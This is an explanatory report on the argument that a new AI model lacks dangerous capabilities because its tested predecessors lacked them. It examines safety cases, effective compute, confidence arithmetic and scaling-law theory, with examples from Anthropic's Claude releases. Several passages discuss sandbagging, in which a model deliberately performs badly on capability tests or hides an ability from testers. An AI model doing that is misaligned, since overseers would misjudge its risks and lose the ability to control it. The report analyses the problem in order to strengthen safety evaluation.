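# Inferring that a new AI model lacks a capability from earlier models and scaling trends

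## What the inference claims and the terms it uses

The inference from predecessors is the argument that a new AI model lacks a dangerous capability because earlier or smaller models lacked it and the step up from them was modest. These capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, mounting serious cyberattacks and automating AI research. A predecessor is an earlier or smaller model that was tested and found to lack the capability. AI companies use the inference mostly to decide how much testing a new model needs, though it can also affect whether they start training one.

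One example is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had ready in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 at length a few months earlier and found that it fell short of certain capability thresholds, the preset levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model. Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment, a full round of dangerous-capability testing, only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute (roughly, the computation behind a model, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy did not require a new assessment.

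Anthropic ran some tests on Opus 4.1 anyway, all of them automated. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on a set of creative biology questions and Opus 4 had scored 0.47, with a margin of error of 0.09 on each. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, where Opus 4 had solved 16, and did slightly worse on several AI research tasks. Anthropic skipped uplift trials (which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help), expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw harmful results out of the model), and new testing by government partners, all of which are expensive. Conclusions about anything in Opus 4.1 that only those methods can reveal therefore rested on evidence about Opus 4.

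An inference from earlier models is always about a particular threshold, and a model can be safely below one threshold while its developer has given up trying to show that it is below another. Anthropic had already placed Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the third tier of its safeguards, as a precaution. The finding carried over from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 was about the next tier up, whose biological threshold concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

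### Safety cases and inability arguments

Safety engineers use this kind of reasoning in safety cases, in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the burden of proof is on the developer, so the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. A developer who relies on an old test must therefore argue that the result still applies to the new model, even if nothing alarming has turned up in it. Critics object that a poor safety case gives false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there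 is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that could fill a safety case for AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would reliably choose not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. The inability argument is the simplest. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". This means the model would not be capable enough to do X even if its filters and monitoring were removed and a determined criminal were using it.

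In the standard argument that Clymer and colleagues lay out, a red team lists the ways in which people or the model itself could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model would be able to do if it could do the real thing. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after being fine-tuned to succeed at them. The developer must also show that this fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable while people modify it during deployment, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. A developer who infers from earlier models replaces the new model's test result with the claim that an earlier model failed the tasks and the new one is not much better, but must still establish the rest of the argument.

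Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies mostly relied on inability arguments, openly or implicitly, for the systems of the day. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, calls inability the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute also warns that confidence in this argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. When developers infer inability from earlier models, each untested step up reduces the margin, which is the distance remaining between the test results and the threshold.

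By 2026 that margin had shrunk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training. The company said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had this capability, and applied the safeguards. It claimed that the model lacked the capability only for a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

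### Why argue from earlier models at all

The most obvious reason to infer rather than test is that thorough testing takes a lot of effort. An uplift trial needs human participants, and expert red-teaming needs scarce specialists. Anthropic says it may leave out such work for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change the risk assessment. This is sensible if the premise holds, but whether a model pushes the frontier in the relevant domain is itself a judgment about capability, made before the most thorough tests are run.

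Testing also takes time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic aimed to finish testing and make the resulting decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. The company has since rewritten the policy more than once, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. A developer that updates its models every few months could spend a good part of the year testing.

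Developers also have to make some decisions before they can test the finished model. They must decide whether to start a training run, when there is nothing to test, and whether to continue it, when there are only partly trained snapshots. They must also decide how tightly to guard the result against theft. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to monitoring a model's capabilities during pretraining, the initial training on large bodies of text, and to pausing if they matched those of a model that needed stronger security than the company yet had. Keeping this kind of commitment requires some way to compare an unfinished model with a finished one.

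### Training compute, scaling laws and effective compute

The usual starting point for measuring "modestly larger or better trained" is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training uses data to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, which researchers count as floating point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The drafters of the code of practice, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, expected hundreds of models to exceed this threshold within a few years. The research group Epoch AI, in *GATE* (2025), estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a single chip would need more than three centuries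 to reach the threshold.

A scaling law is a systematic relationship between performance and an input such as model size, data or compute. Researchers fit one by training models at several sizes and drawing a curve through the results. *GATE* reports that simple functions of compute predict the performance of AI systems remarkably well. This is the main reason to hope that a small increase in compute will bring only a small increase in ability.

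Effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods, which raw compute does not. According to the studies that *GATE* draws on, the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy has halved every 9 to 16 months. The effective compute of a new model trained with better methods is the amount of training compute the baseline methods would have needed to match its performance. If g(C) is the performance that the baseline methods reach with training compute C, and the new model performs at level p, then its effective compute is the value of C at which g(C) = p. Anthropic similarly defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute.

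Suppose the predecessor was trained with 10^25 FLOP and the new model with twice that, using methods that are 1.8 times as efficient. The new model should then perform like one trained the old way on 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so effective compute has risen 3.6-fold (2 × 1.8). At the pace of progress just given, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain takes roughly eight to fourteen months, so the example is an ordinary one. If the methods had been twice as efficient rather than 1.8 times, effective compute would have risen exactly fourfold, and the rule that applied to Opus 4.1 would have required the developer to run a full round of tests. Efficiency is hard to measure, and here an error of about a tenth would change whether those tests were required.

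The efficiency figure may vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f grows with C, a developer who measures a gain of 1.8 on small experimental runs will underestimate the gain on the large run. In *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that its version of effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and omits the quality and availability of data. In 2024 Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question.

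Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A model that can try many answers, or reason for longer before giving one, may solve problems that would otherwise need a bigger model. *GATE* combines the two as C × ι^(1/m), where C is training compute, ι is the multiple of runtime computation and m is between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in runtime computation is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, which is much larger than the factor of 3.6 in the example. Most single techniques can use no more than a ten- to hundredfold increase in runtime computation. If evaluators tested the predecessor with little runtime computation and customers will run its successor with a lot, the gap in training compute badly understates the difference between the two models.

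### Upward, downward and forward

The inference can run upward from weaker models that failed, downward from a stronger model that someone has tested, or forward along a trend over time. Each form needs different premises, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as support for another.

Opus 4.1 was an upward case. Let a be the predecessor's ability, d the step up to the new model and T the threshold. The claim is that a + d is less than T. Testing the predecessor gives an estimate of a, and the developer estimates d from effective compute or a few quick benchmarks. A direct test of the new model would measure a + d, while the upward argument adds two separate estimates. The estimate of d is the weaker of the two because nobody has yet examined the new model closely.

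Inferring from a stronger model to a weaker one doesn't require d, because if the stronger model is below the threshold, the weaker one is too. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for Claude Opus 4.8, which it judged not to advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The EU's code of practice also lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk.

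The downward form requires ranking the models on the dangerous ability itself. Overall strength is not enough, because a model can be weaker in general and better at virology. The ranking can be hard to establish. On automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. The direct tests could not establish the order by themselves, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this domain and that Opus 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold.

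The forward form starts from a series of models and extends the trend. Its conclusion is often about a date, or about a model that does not yet exist, so there may be no direct test to compare it with. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues include a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), plus an allowance for further training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for informal forecasts of how far test results would improve before the next full round. Both versions assume that the rate of progress will hold, which is a stronger assumption than that one particular step was small. A forward argument therefore becomes outdated over time, unlike the result of a test run on a fixed model under fixed conditions.

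All these arguments inherit the flaws of direct tests. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, can fall short. If testers missed something Opus 4 could do, new tests of Opus 4.1 would have been another chance to find it. An inference from Opus 4 repeats the mistake, and would repeat it for the next model if the developer kept reasoning the same way.

There are three main doubts about this inference. First, abilities may increase suddenly, as they seem to have done in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it called a "large increase in capabilities". Second, training methods change, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes advances that help only at larger scale, so smaller earlier models could not have shown their benefit. Third, effective compute may not be comparable between developers, because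 *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that its own estimates cannot correct for differences in training data, and companies often do not disclose training details.

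## The inference written out as a structured argument

Each of these three doubts applies to a different premise of the inference from predecessors, and developers often leave those premises unstated. Safety engineers write down such premises in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Goemans and colleagues used CAE for their template on cyberattacks. It suits this inference because one of its standard steps replaces a claim about one object with a claim about another.

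### Claims, arguments and substitution

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "this model cannot find flaws in unfamiliar software". Evidence is a record of an observation, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to the evidence or narrower claims that support it. A finished case looks like a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied real cases and reduced their arguments to a small set of reusable blocks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, list five: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, calculating it, attaching evidence to it directly, and substituting a claim about something else.

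Bloomfield and colleagues define substitution as turning a claim about one object into a claim about an "equivalent object". Goemans and colleagues require only a similar object. In their example, the claim that a system is bad at finding vulnerabilities becomes the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. The inference from predecessors replaces a claim about the new model with a claim about an earlier one. Nobody thinks the two models are equivalent, since a developer would hardly release a new model that was no better than the old one. The argument therefore has to show that they are similar enough in one particular respect.

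The step from the substitute claim to the original claim is valid only if a further assumption, called a side-claim, holds. In the vulnerability example, the side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions resemble real attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, write the step as (W and S) implies C, where C is the original claim, S is its substitute and W is the side-claim. They argue that if S only makes C likely, either the reasoning is wrong or a premise is missing. "Model N failed, so the slightly better model N+1 would probably fail too" is a step of this kind, and most of the disagreement is about the missing premises.

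Engineers record their doubts as defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater only removes support. A new training method is usually an undercutting defeater, because it makes model N's failure less informative without showing that model N+1 has the dangerous ability. Bloomfield and Rushby would then mark the claim about model N+1 as unsupported rather than false, and the developer could restore support by testing model N+1.

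### Scaling trends in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues give trends within a model family a minor role. Their main evidence of inability comes from direct tests, in which evaluators set the system hacking challenges and check that it does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They use the trend much lower in the argument tree, where they consider sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly in tests. Supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, should expose sandbagging, because a model could not evade it without a sudden and significant jump in ability. If a model family's task scores, or its error at predicting text, change steadily with size or compute, Goemans and colleagues count that as "some evidence" against such a jump.

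The trend therefore helps to show that a test of the new model is trustworthy, but someone still has to run the test. Even then, according to the template, fine-tuning could miss an ability without any jump, for instance because the worked examples suit the model badly. Clymer and colleagues also give extrapolation a supporting role. They suggest forecasting ability from training compute as one way to argue that a system will stay incapable while people modify it after release, provided there is a comfortable margin. Neither template uses a predecessor's failure as the main proof that a new model lacks an ability, so a developer who does so relies more on scaling trends than either group of researchers did.

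### The argument tree for a new model

In this argument, model N is the tested predecessor, model N+1 is the new model, and X is the dangerous capability. The top claim is that model N+1 lacks X. The evidence at the bottom is a record showing that model N scored below the threshold on tests for X. Two substitutions connect them. The first replaces "model N+1 lacks X" with "model N lacks X", and the second replaces "model N lacks X" with "model N failed the tests". Keeping these substitutions separate follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to separate what the evidence measured from what the engineer wants to conclude from it. Together, the substitutions require five side-claims.

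| Side-claim | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predecessor:** tests established model N's inability well | Determined users could get more out of model N than the testers did | Results that stopped improving as testers, including outside ones, put in more effort |
| **Measurement:** the developer measured the increase in effective compute correctly | The new methods save more compute at full scale than in small experiments | Efficiency measurements at several sizes, some near full scale, with a stated error |
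| **Smoothness:** ability at X changes smoothly over the interval | X needs several skills together, and model N lacked only one | Scores on graded, easier versions of X across several models and partly trained snapshots |
| **Methods:** the developer trained both models in similar ways | Model N+1 had new training on tasks close to X | A full list of changes to data and post-training, with experiments that apply each change to model N |
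| **Margin:** the margin exceeds the expected gain | The forecast is too low, or real harm begins below the threshold | A forecast range that stays below the threshold, and trials showing what the threshold means in practice |

In the earlier formula, a + d < T, the predecessor claim is about the ability a. The measurement, smoothness and methods claims are about the step d, and the margin claim is that d is less than the distance from a to the threshold T. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, model N scored 40 and the developer expects a gain of 12. The margin is 20 points, which is 8 more than the expected gain. If the forecast could be wrong by 10 points, the conclusion does not follow, so the margin must be larger than the expected gain and the forecasting error combined.

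The measurement and methods claims are distinct. Effective compute already allows for better methods, but only through a single number, which depends on the tests the developer used to measure it. New training aimed at laboratory troubleshooting or software exploits could raise X a great deal while hardly changing a score averaged over general benchmarks. A correct figure for effective compute would then give a badly wrong estimate of d.

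Reliability engineers faced much the same problem with hardware. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that data from an old system often represent a new one poorly because they don't reflect changes to the system, its use and its environment. It recommends modelling the expected change and says that only expert judgment can supply the estimate. Changes in use could also make the inference fail for AI. Even if the two models had identical training, the new one might be given better tools or extra runtime computation.

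None of the five side-claims covers that case, and there may be other gaps. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest that an engineer who cannot yet complete a step should add a "something missing here" claim and leave it without evidence, which stops an incomplete list from looking complete.

The tree can also hide circular reasoning, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes in a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments. A developer might decide that model N+1 needs only light testing because it is not much better than model N, and then cite the light tests to show that it is not much better. The light tests are evidence of this only if they could have revealed a large gain in X.

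### What a predecessor's failure is worth as evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar problem in conventional software. A team wants to show that its test oracle, which it uses to judge whether each test passed, is sound. The team validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. That validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give it no value as evidence without more information about the changes.

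They reach this verdict by asking how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. For a claim c and evidence e, one measure they use is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for evidence that would be about equally likely either way.

Let c be the claim that model N+1 lacks X, and let e be the fact that model N failed the tests. If model N+1 lacks X, model N would almost certainly have failed, say with probability 0.98. If model N+1 has X because the whole model family has had it for some time, model N would rarely have failed, say with probability 0.10, and the measure of e's support for c is 0.81. But if model N+1 is the first in the family to have X, model N would still have failed with probability 0.98, and the measure is zero.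 Model N's failure is therefore good evidence only against a long-standing ability, and to rule out a new one, the developer has to rely on the claims about the size and smoothness of the step.

Combining old results with a few quick tests of the new model can also create false confidence. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied software that is replaced by a version thought to be better. They found that assessors should not simply apply their beliefs about the old version to the new one, even if they are certain that the new one is more reliable, because doing so makes their predictions too optimistic once test results come in.

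For example, suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one run in 10, while the new version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail one run in 100. The new version then passes 100 runs in a row. Software that fails one run in 10 would almost never pass them all, so an assessor who applies the old beliefs to the new version concludes that it is almost certainly perfect and puts the chance of failure on the next run at about 1 in 380,000. But software that fails one run in 100 passes 100 runs in a row 37% of the time, so the correct chance is about 1 in 370. Similarly, quick tests of a new AI model may rule out an obvious ability but provide little evidence about a slight one. A developer who assumes that any dangerous ability would be obvious will be too confident that the model has none.

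### How the doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of the template, using two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby for calculating the confidence that every premise holds.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the five side-claims. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all five hold is 0.9^5, or 59%. If the developer does not know how they depend on one another, the confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the claims either all hold or all fail, and 50% if no two ever fail together, because the five 10% doubts then add up to 50%. Barrett and colleagues describe this sum as exact for independent doubts, but it is exact only for mutually exclusive ones.

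The true figure is probably above 59%, because one cause can make several side-claims false at once. A new kind of reinforcement learning could make the training methods different, make the measurement of effective compute inaccurate and produce a jump in ability. If those three side-claims always held or failed together, with 90% confidence in the group, the total would be 0.9^3, or 73%. A tradeoff in testing lowers the figure somewhat, because testers who work harder to draw out model N's abilities become surer of its limits but also tend to raise its score, which reduces the margin.

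These percentages describe confidence that the argument holds, not that the model lacks X. A model may lack X even if the argument is faulty. If there is a 50% chance that model N+1 lacks X when a side-claim fails, the developer's overall confidence that it lacks X rises from 59% to about 80%. The additional 21 points come from a prior guess about the model, which a regulator need not accept.

An argument with five side-claims needs about 99% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined had seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment. The acceptable probability that the model has X can be higher, since a model with X will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Still, it would take a good deal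 of evidence to defend 99% confidence that an ability changed smoothly when nobody has thoroughly tested the new model for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed this arithmetic, always held that the absolute numbers meant little but were useful for comparing arguments. In a note added in August 2025, they stopped recommending either rule for general use because they had developed methods that take account of why the premises support the conclusion. One weakness of the old rules is that deleting a premise improves the result. A developer who forgot about training methods would have four side-claims instead of five, and the product would rise from 59% to 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 other proposals for quantifying confidence and got implausible results from every one.

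*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) replaces the single probability with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This would distinguish a developer who has no data on smoothness from one whose data conflict, although both might report 50%. In the paper's worked example, lower confidence in one assumption reduced confidence in the top claim and made that confidence less certain.

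Even the crude rules show where more work would help. If a developer is 99% sure of four side-claims and 70% sure that ability changes smoothly, confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed 70%, and refining the effective compute figure further will barely change that confidence.

### Chains of small steps

A developer who releases models often will be tempted to repeat the inference. Suppose each new model has three times the effective compute of the one before, and a rule requires a full round of testing after a fourfold increase. If the developer compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, the rule never applies. After five releases, effective compute has grown 243-fold without a full round of testing.

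The rule works if the baseline stays at the last fully tested model. The first new model is threefold above the baseline, which is under the fourfold threshold, so it needs no full round. The second is ninefold above the baseline and does need one. The developer therefore tests every second model. The rule that applied to Opus 4.1 was this safer version, since it counted from the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. It stays safe only if the developer is strict about what counts as an assessment. If a batch of automated tests or a written inference can reset the baseline, a 243-fold increase could again build up without a full round.

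Confidence also falls with each step, because the conclusion about model N+1 becomes a premise in the argument about model N+2. Each further step adds its own claims about measurement, smoothness, methods and margin. If every claim is 90% likely to be true and independent of the others, the developer's confidence falls from 59% after one step to 39% after two and 25% after three. It would fall more slowly if one well-supported trend covered all the steps, because the same evidence would then support the smoothness claim in each.

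The margin shrinks with each new model, even if the trend is good. If model N is 20 points below the threshold and each later model gains 8, the first two use up 16 points and the third crosses the threshold. Each gain is less than half of the original margin, so a developer who keeps comparing gains with that margin will approve all three models.

Aviation engineers also extend their confidence in stages, but they gather evidence as they go. Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers at first need assurance only for the early months and the first few aircraft, and can extend it as operating experience accumulates. A chain of inferences from model N adds no new evidence about X unless someone tests a later model.

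### Where inability arguments run out

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant. They rate such arguments highly on practicality and strength of assurance, but poorly on scalability to more capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities evaluators test for. They therefore expect developers to move on to the other three kinds of argument in turn, starting with outside controls.

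Some researchers expected the first of these moves to come quickly. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that models were reaching top benchmark scores faster and faster. One test of biology skills came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to human experts' score of about 79%.

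The prediction has held for some thresholds and failed for others. For Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic kept the claim of inability only for novel weapons. Developers seem to abandon these arguments one threshold at a time and then make them again for the next threshold up. The inference from predecessors is likely to fail before direct testing does, because its safety margin must cover the expected gain and the forecasting error as well as flaws in the original tests. It is weaker still when models N and N+1 both score close to the maximum on a benchmark, because the scores no longer show how much the model improved.

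Inability will probably remain part of later arguments. The AI Security Institute expects that a case built on safeguards against misuse will still have to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Sandbagging is a particular worry for that claim, because a model capable of such harm might also be able to hide its ability from testers. Trends across earlier models are then useful for checking whether a surprisingly low test score is believable, as Goemans and colleagues proposed.

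## Theory: how an ability can appear between two models

The smoothness claim in the argument tree rests mostly on scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts text. But a model's predictions can improve slowly and steadily while its ability to do a particular task goes from nothing to nearly complete. Several theories explain how this could happen, and they differ on how much ability a new model could gain from a small increase in compute.

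### The loss curve and what it leaves out

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the words that actually came next, so lower is better. As training compute grows, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way. The rest is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The values of all three constants apply only to one model design and training method.

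*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) quotes the version of the scaling law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The floor is 1.61, and the reducible loss is 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 for a model with N parameters trained on D words (strictly, word fragments). Compute is roughly 6ND operations, so doubling both N and D quadruples it. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion words, this doubling cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth (α ≈ 0.15). The total loss falls by only 2.5%, from 1.86 to 1.81, and the typical probability the model gives to the right word rises from 15.6% to 16.4%.

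A model's average loss over so much text is a poor measure of any single skill. Arora and Goyal use the example of councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A model that cannot tell who "they" are, and gives each group equal probability, has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on that question. If a skill like this matters for one word in 100,000, going from guessing to certainty about the right answer lowers the model's average loss by about 0.000007, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

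Loss is also a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and by their scores on six hard benchmarks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models came from six families and had different post-training, so loss may well be more informative for comparing models from the same family that were trained the same way.

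### Tasks with many steps

When a task has many steps, slow improvement on each step can produce fast improvement on the whole task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the simplifying assumptions that each step succeeds with probability p and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. If p rises from 93% to 97%, the chance of completing a 50-step task rises about eightfold, from about 3% (0.93^50) to about 22% (0.97^50). The number of steps that the AI model can complete half the time, ln(0.5)/ln(p), rises from about 10 to about 23.

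Critics of claims about emergent abilities argue that all-or-nothing scoring like this creates the apparent jumps. But such scoring is often right for a safety argument, because an attack that fails at the last step may do no harm.

Suppose that the error rate on each step shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, with α at 0.15. Cutting the error rate from 7% to 3% then takes nearly 300 times as much compute. A fourfold increase in compute cuts it only to 5.7%, which raises success on the 50-step task from 2.7% to 5.3%. Under the same assumptions, if the predecessor succeeds at a long task 2% of the time, the new model succeeds about 4% of the time, however many steps the task has. So compounding alone is not enough to produce a large jump between two models of similar size. Errors on the relevant steps must also fall much faster than the average loss, as they might if the developer trains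 the new model on those steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy declined as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

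Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. A developer who compared only pretraining compute would have missed this improvement.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to METR's tests of AI agents, treating each minute that a human would need for a task as carrying a constant risk of failure. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should then succeed about 3% of the time on five-hour tasks. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. If it falls at a rate at the steep end of the published estimates for leading models, the same agent would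 succeed on five-hour tasks about 16% of the time. A developer who assumed constant risk would therefore underestimate what the predecessor could already do on long tasks.

Even the direction of the change is uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind cannot determine this direction, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the risk appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data, they gave evidence against a declining or constant risk, though this depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

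### What a failed test says about the next model

Forecasters often assume that a test score follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. If p is the success rate, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k + b·log10(C),

where k is a constant and b is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds rise with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the predecessor scores 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, and the new model has four times the compute. Since log10(4) is 0.602, a slope of 2 multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or 3.3, and the new model scores about 6%. A slope of 6 multiplies them by e^3.6, or 37, and the new model scores about 43%. If the capability threshold is 20%, the developer's conclusion depends entirely on the slope.

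Testing the predecessor does not reveal the slope, and even if the predecessor fails every trial, its true success rate may remain uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 3% will fail all of 100 independent trials about 5% of the time, so zero successes in 100 trials rule out only rates above about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. The table gives the new model's success rate after a fourfold increase in compute.

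| Predecessor's true success rate | Slope of 2 | Slope of 4 | Slope of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 43% |
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 53% |

A new model could therefore succeed more than half the time even if its predecessor failed all 100 trials. Testing an even smaller model hardly helps to estimate the slope, because that model would probably fail every trial whether the slope is shallow or steep. Suppose the predecessor's true success rate is 2% and an older model had a tenth of its compute. The older model would fail all 100 trials with 76% probability if the slope is 2 and with more than 99% probability if it is 6.

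Real trials are also less informative than this calculation assumes. Zhao notes an earlier finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. If 100 trials consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks, and runs of the same task always have the same result, the trials provide only ten independent observations. Zero successes would then be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 26%.

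The average score on a benchmark can rise gradually with compute even when performance on each question rises steeply, because different questions become solvable at different amounts of compute. A developer who uses the slope from a broad benchmark to forecast one specific dangerous task may therefore underestimate how fast that task becomes feasible.

To find the slope, developers need a measurement that changes before the model starts to succeed. Patel and colleagues gave models expert solutions and measured how highly the models rated each successive word, since a model that cannot solve a problem may still rate the crucial steps highly. They then used early snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a logistic curve in the logarithm of training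 steps. The benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can forecast scores on hard reasoning tasks.

### Abilities learned in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as facts or simple algorithms. A model learns each quantum either completely or not at all, starting with the most frequently used. The kth most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(β+1), where β is a constant. If every quantum reduces the loss equally wherever it applies, the reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to the sum of these shares for all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^−β. The average loss therefore follows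 a power law even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. As they trained larger networks or used more data, the networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, while the average loss over all puzzles fell smoothly.

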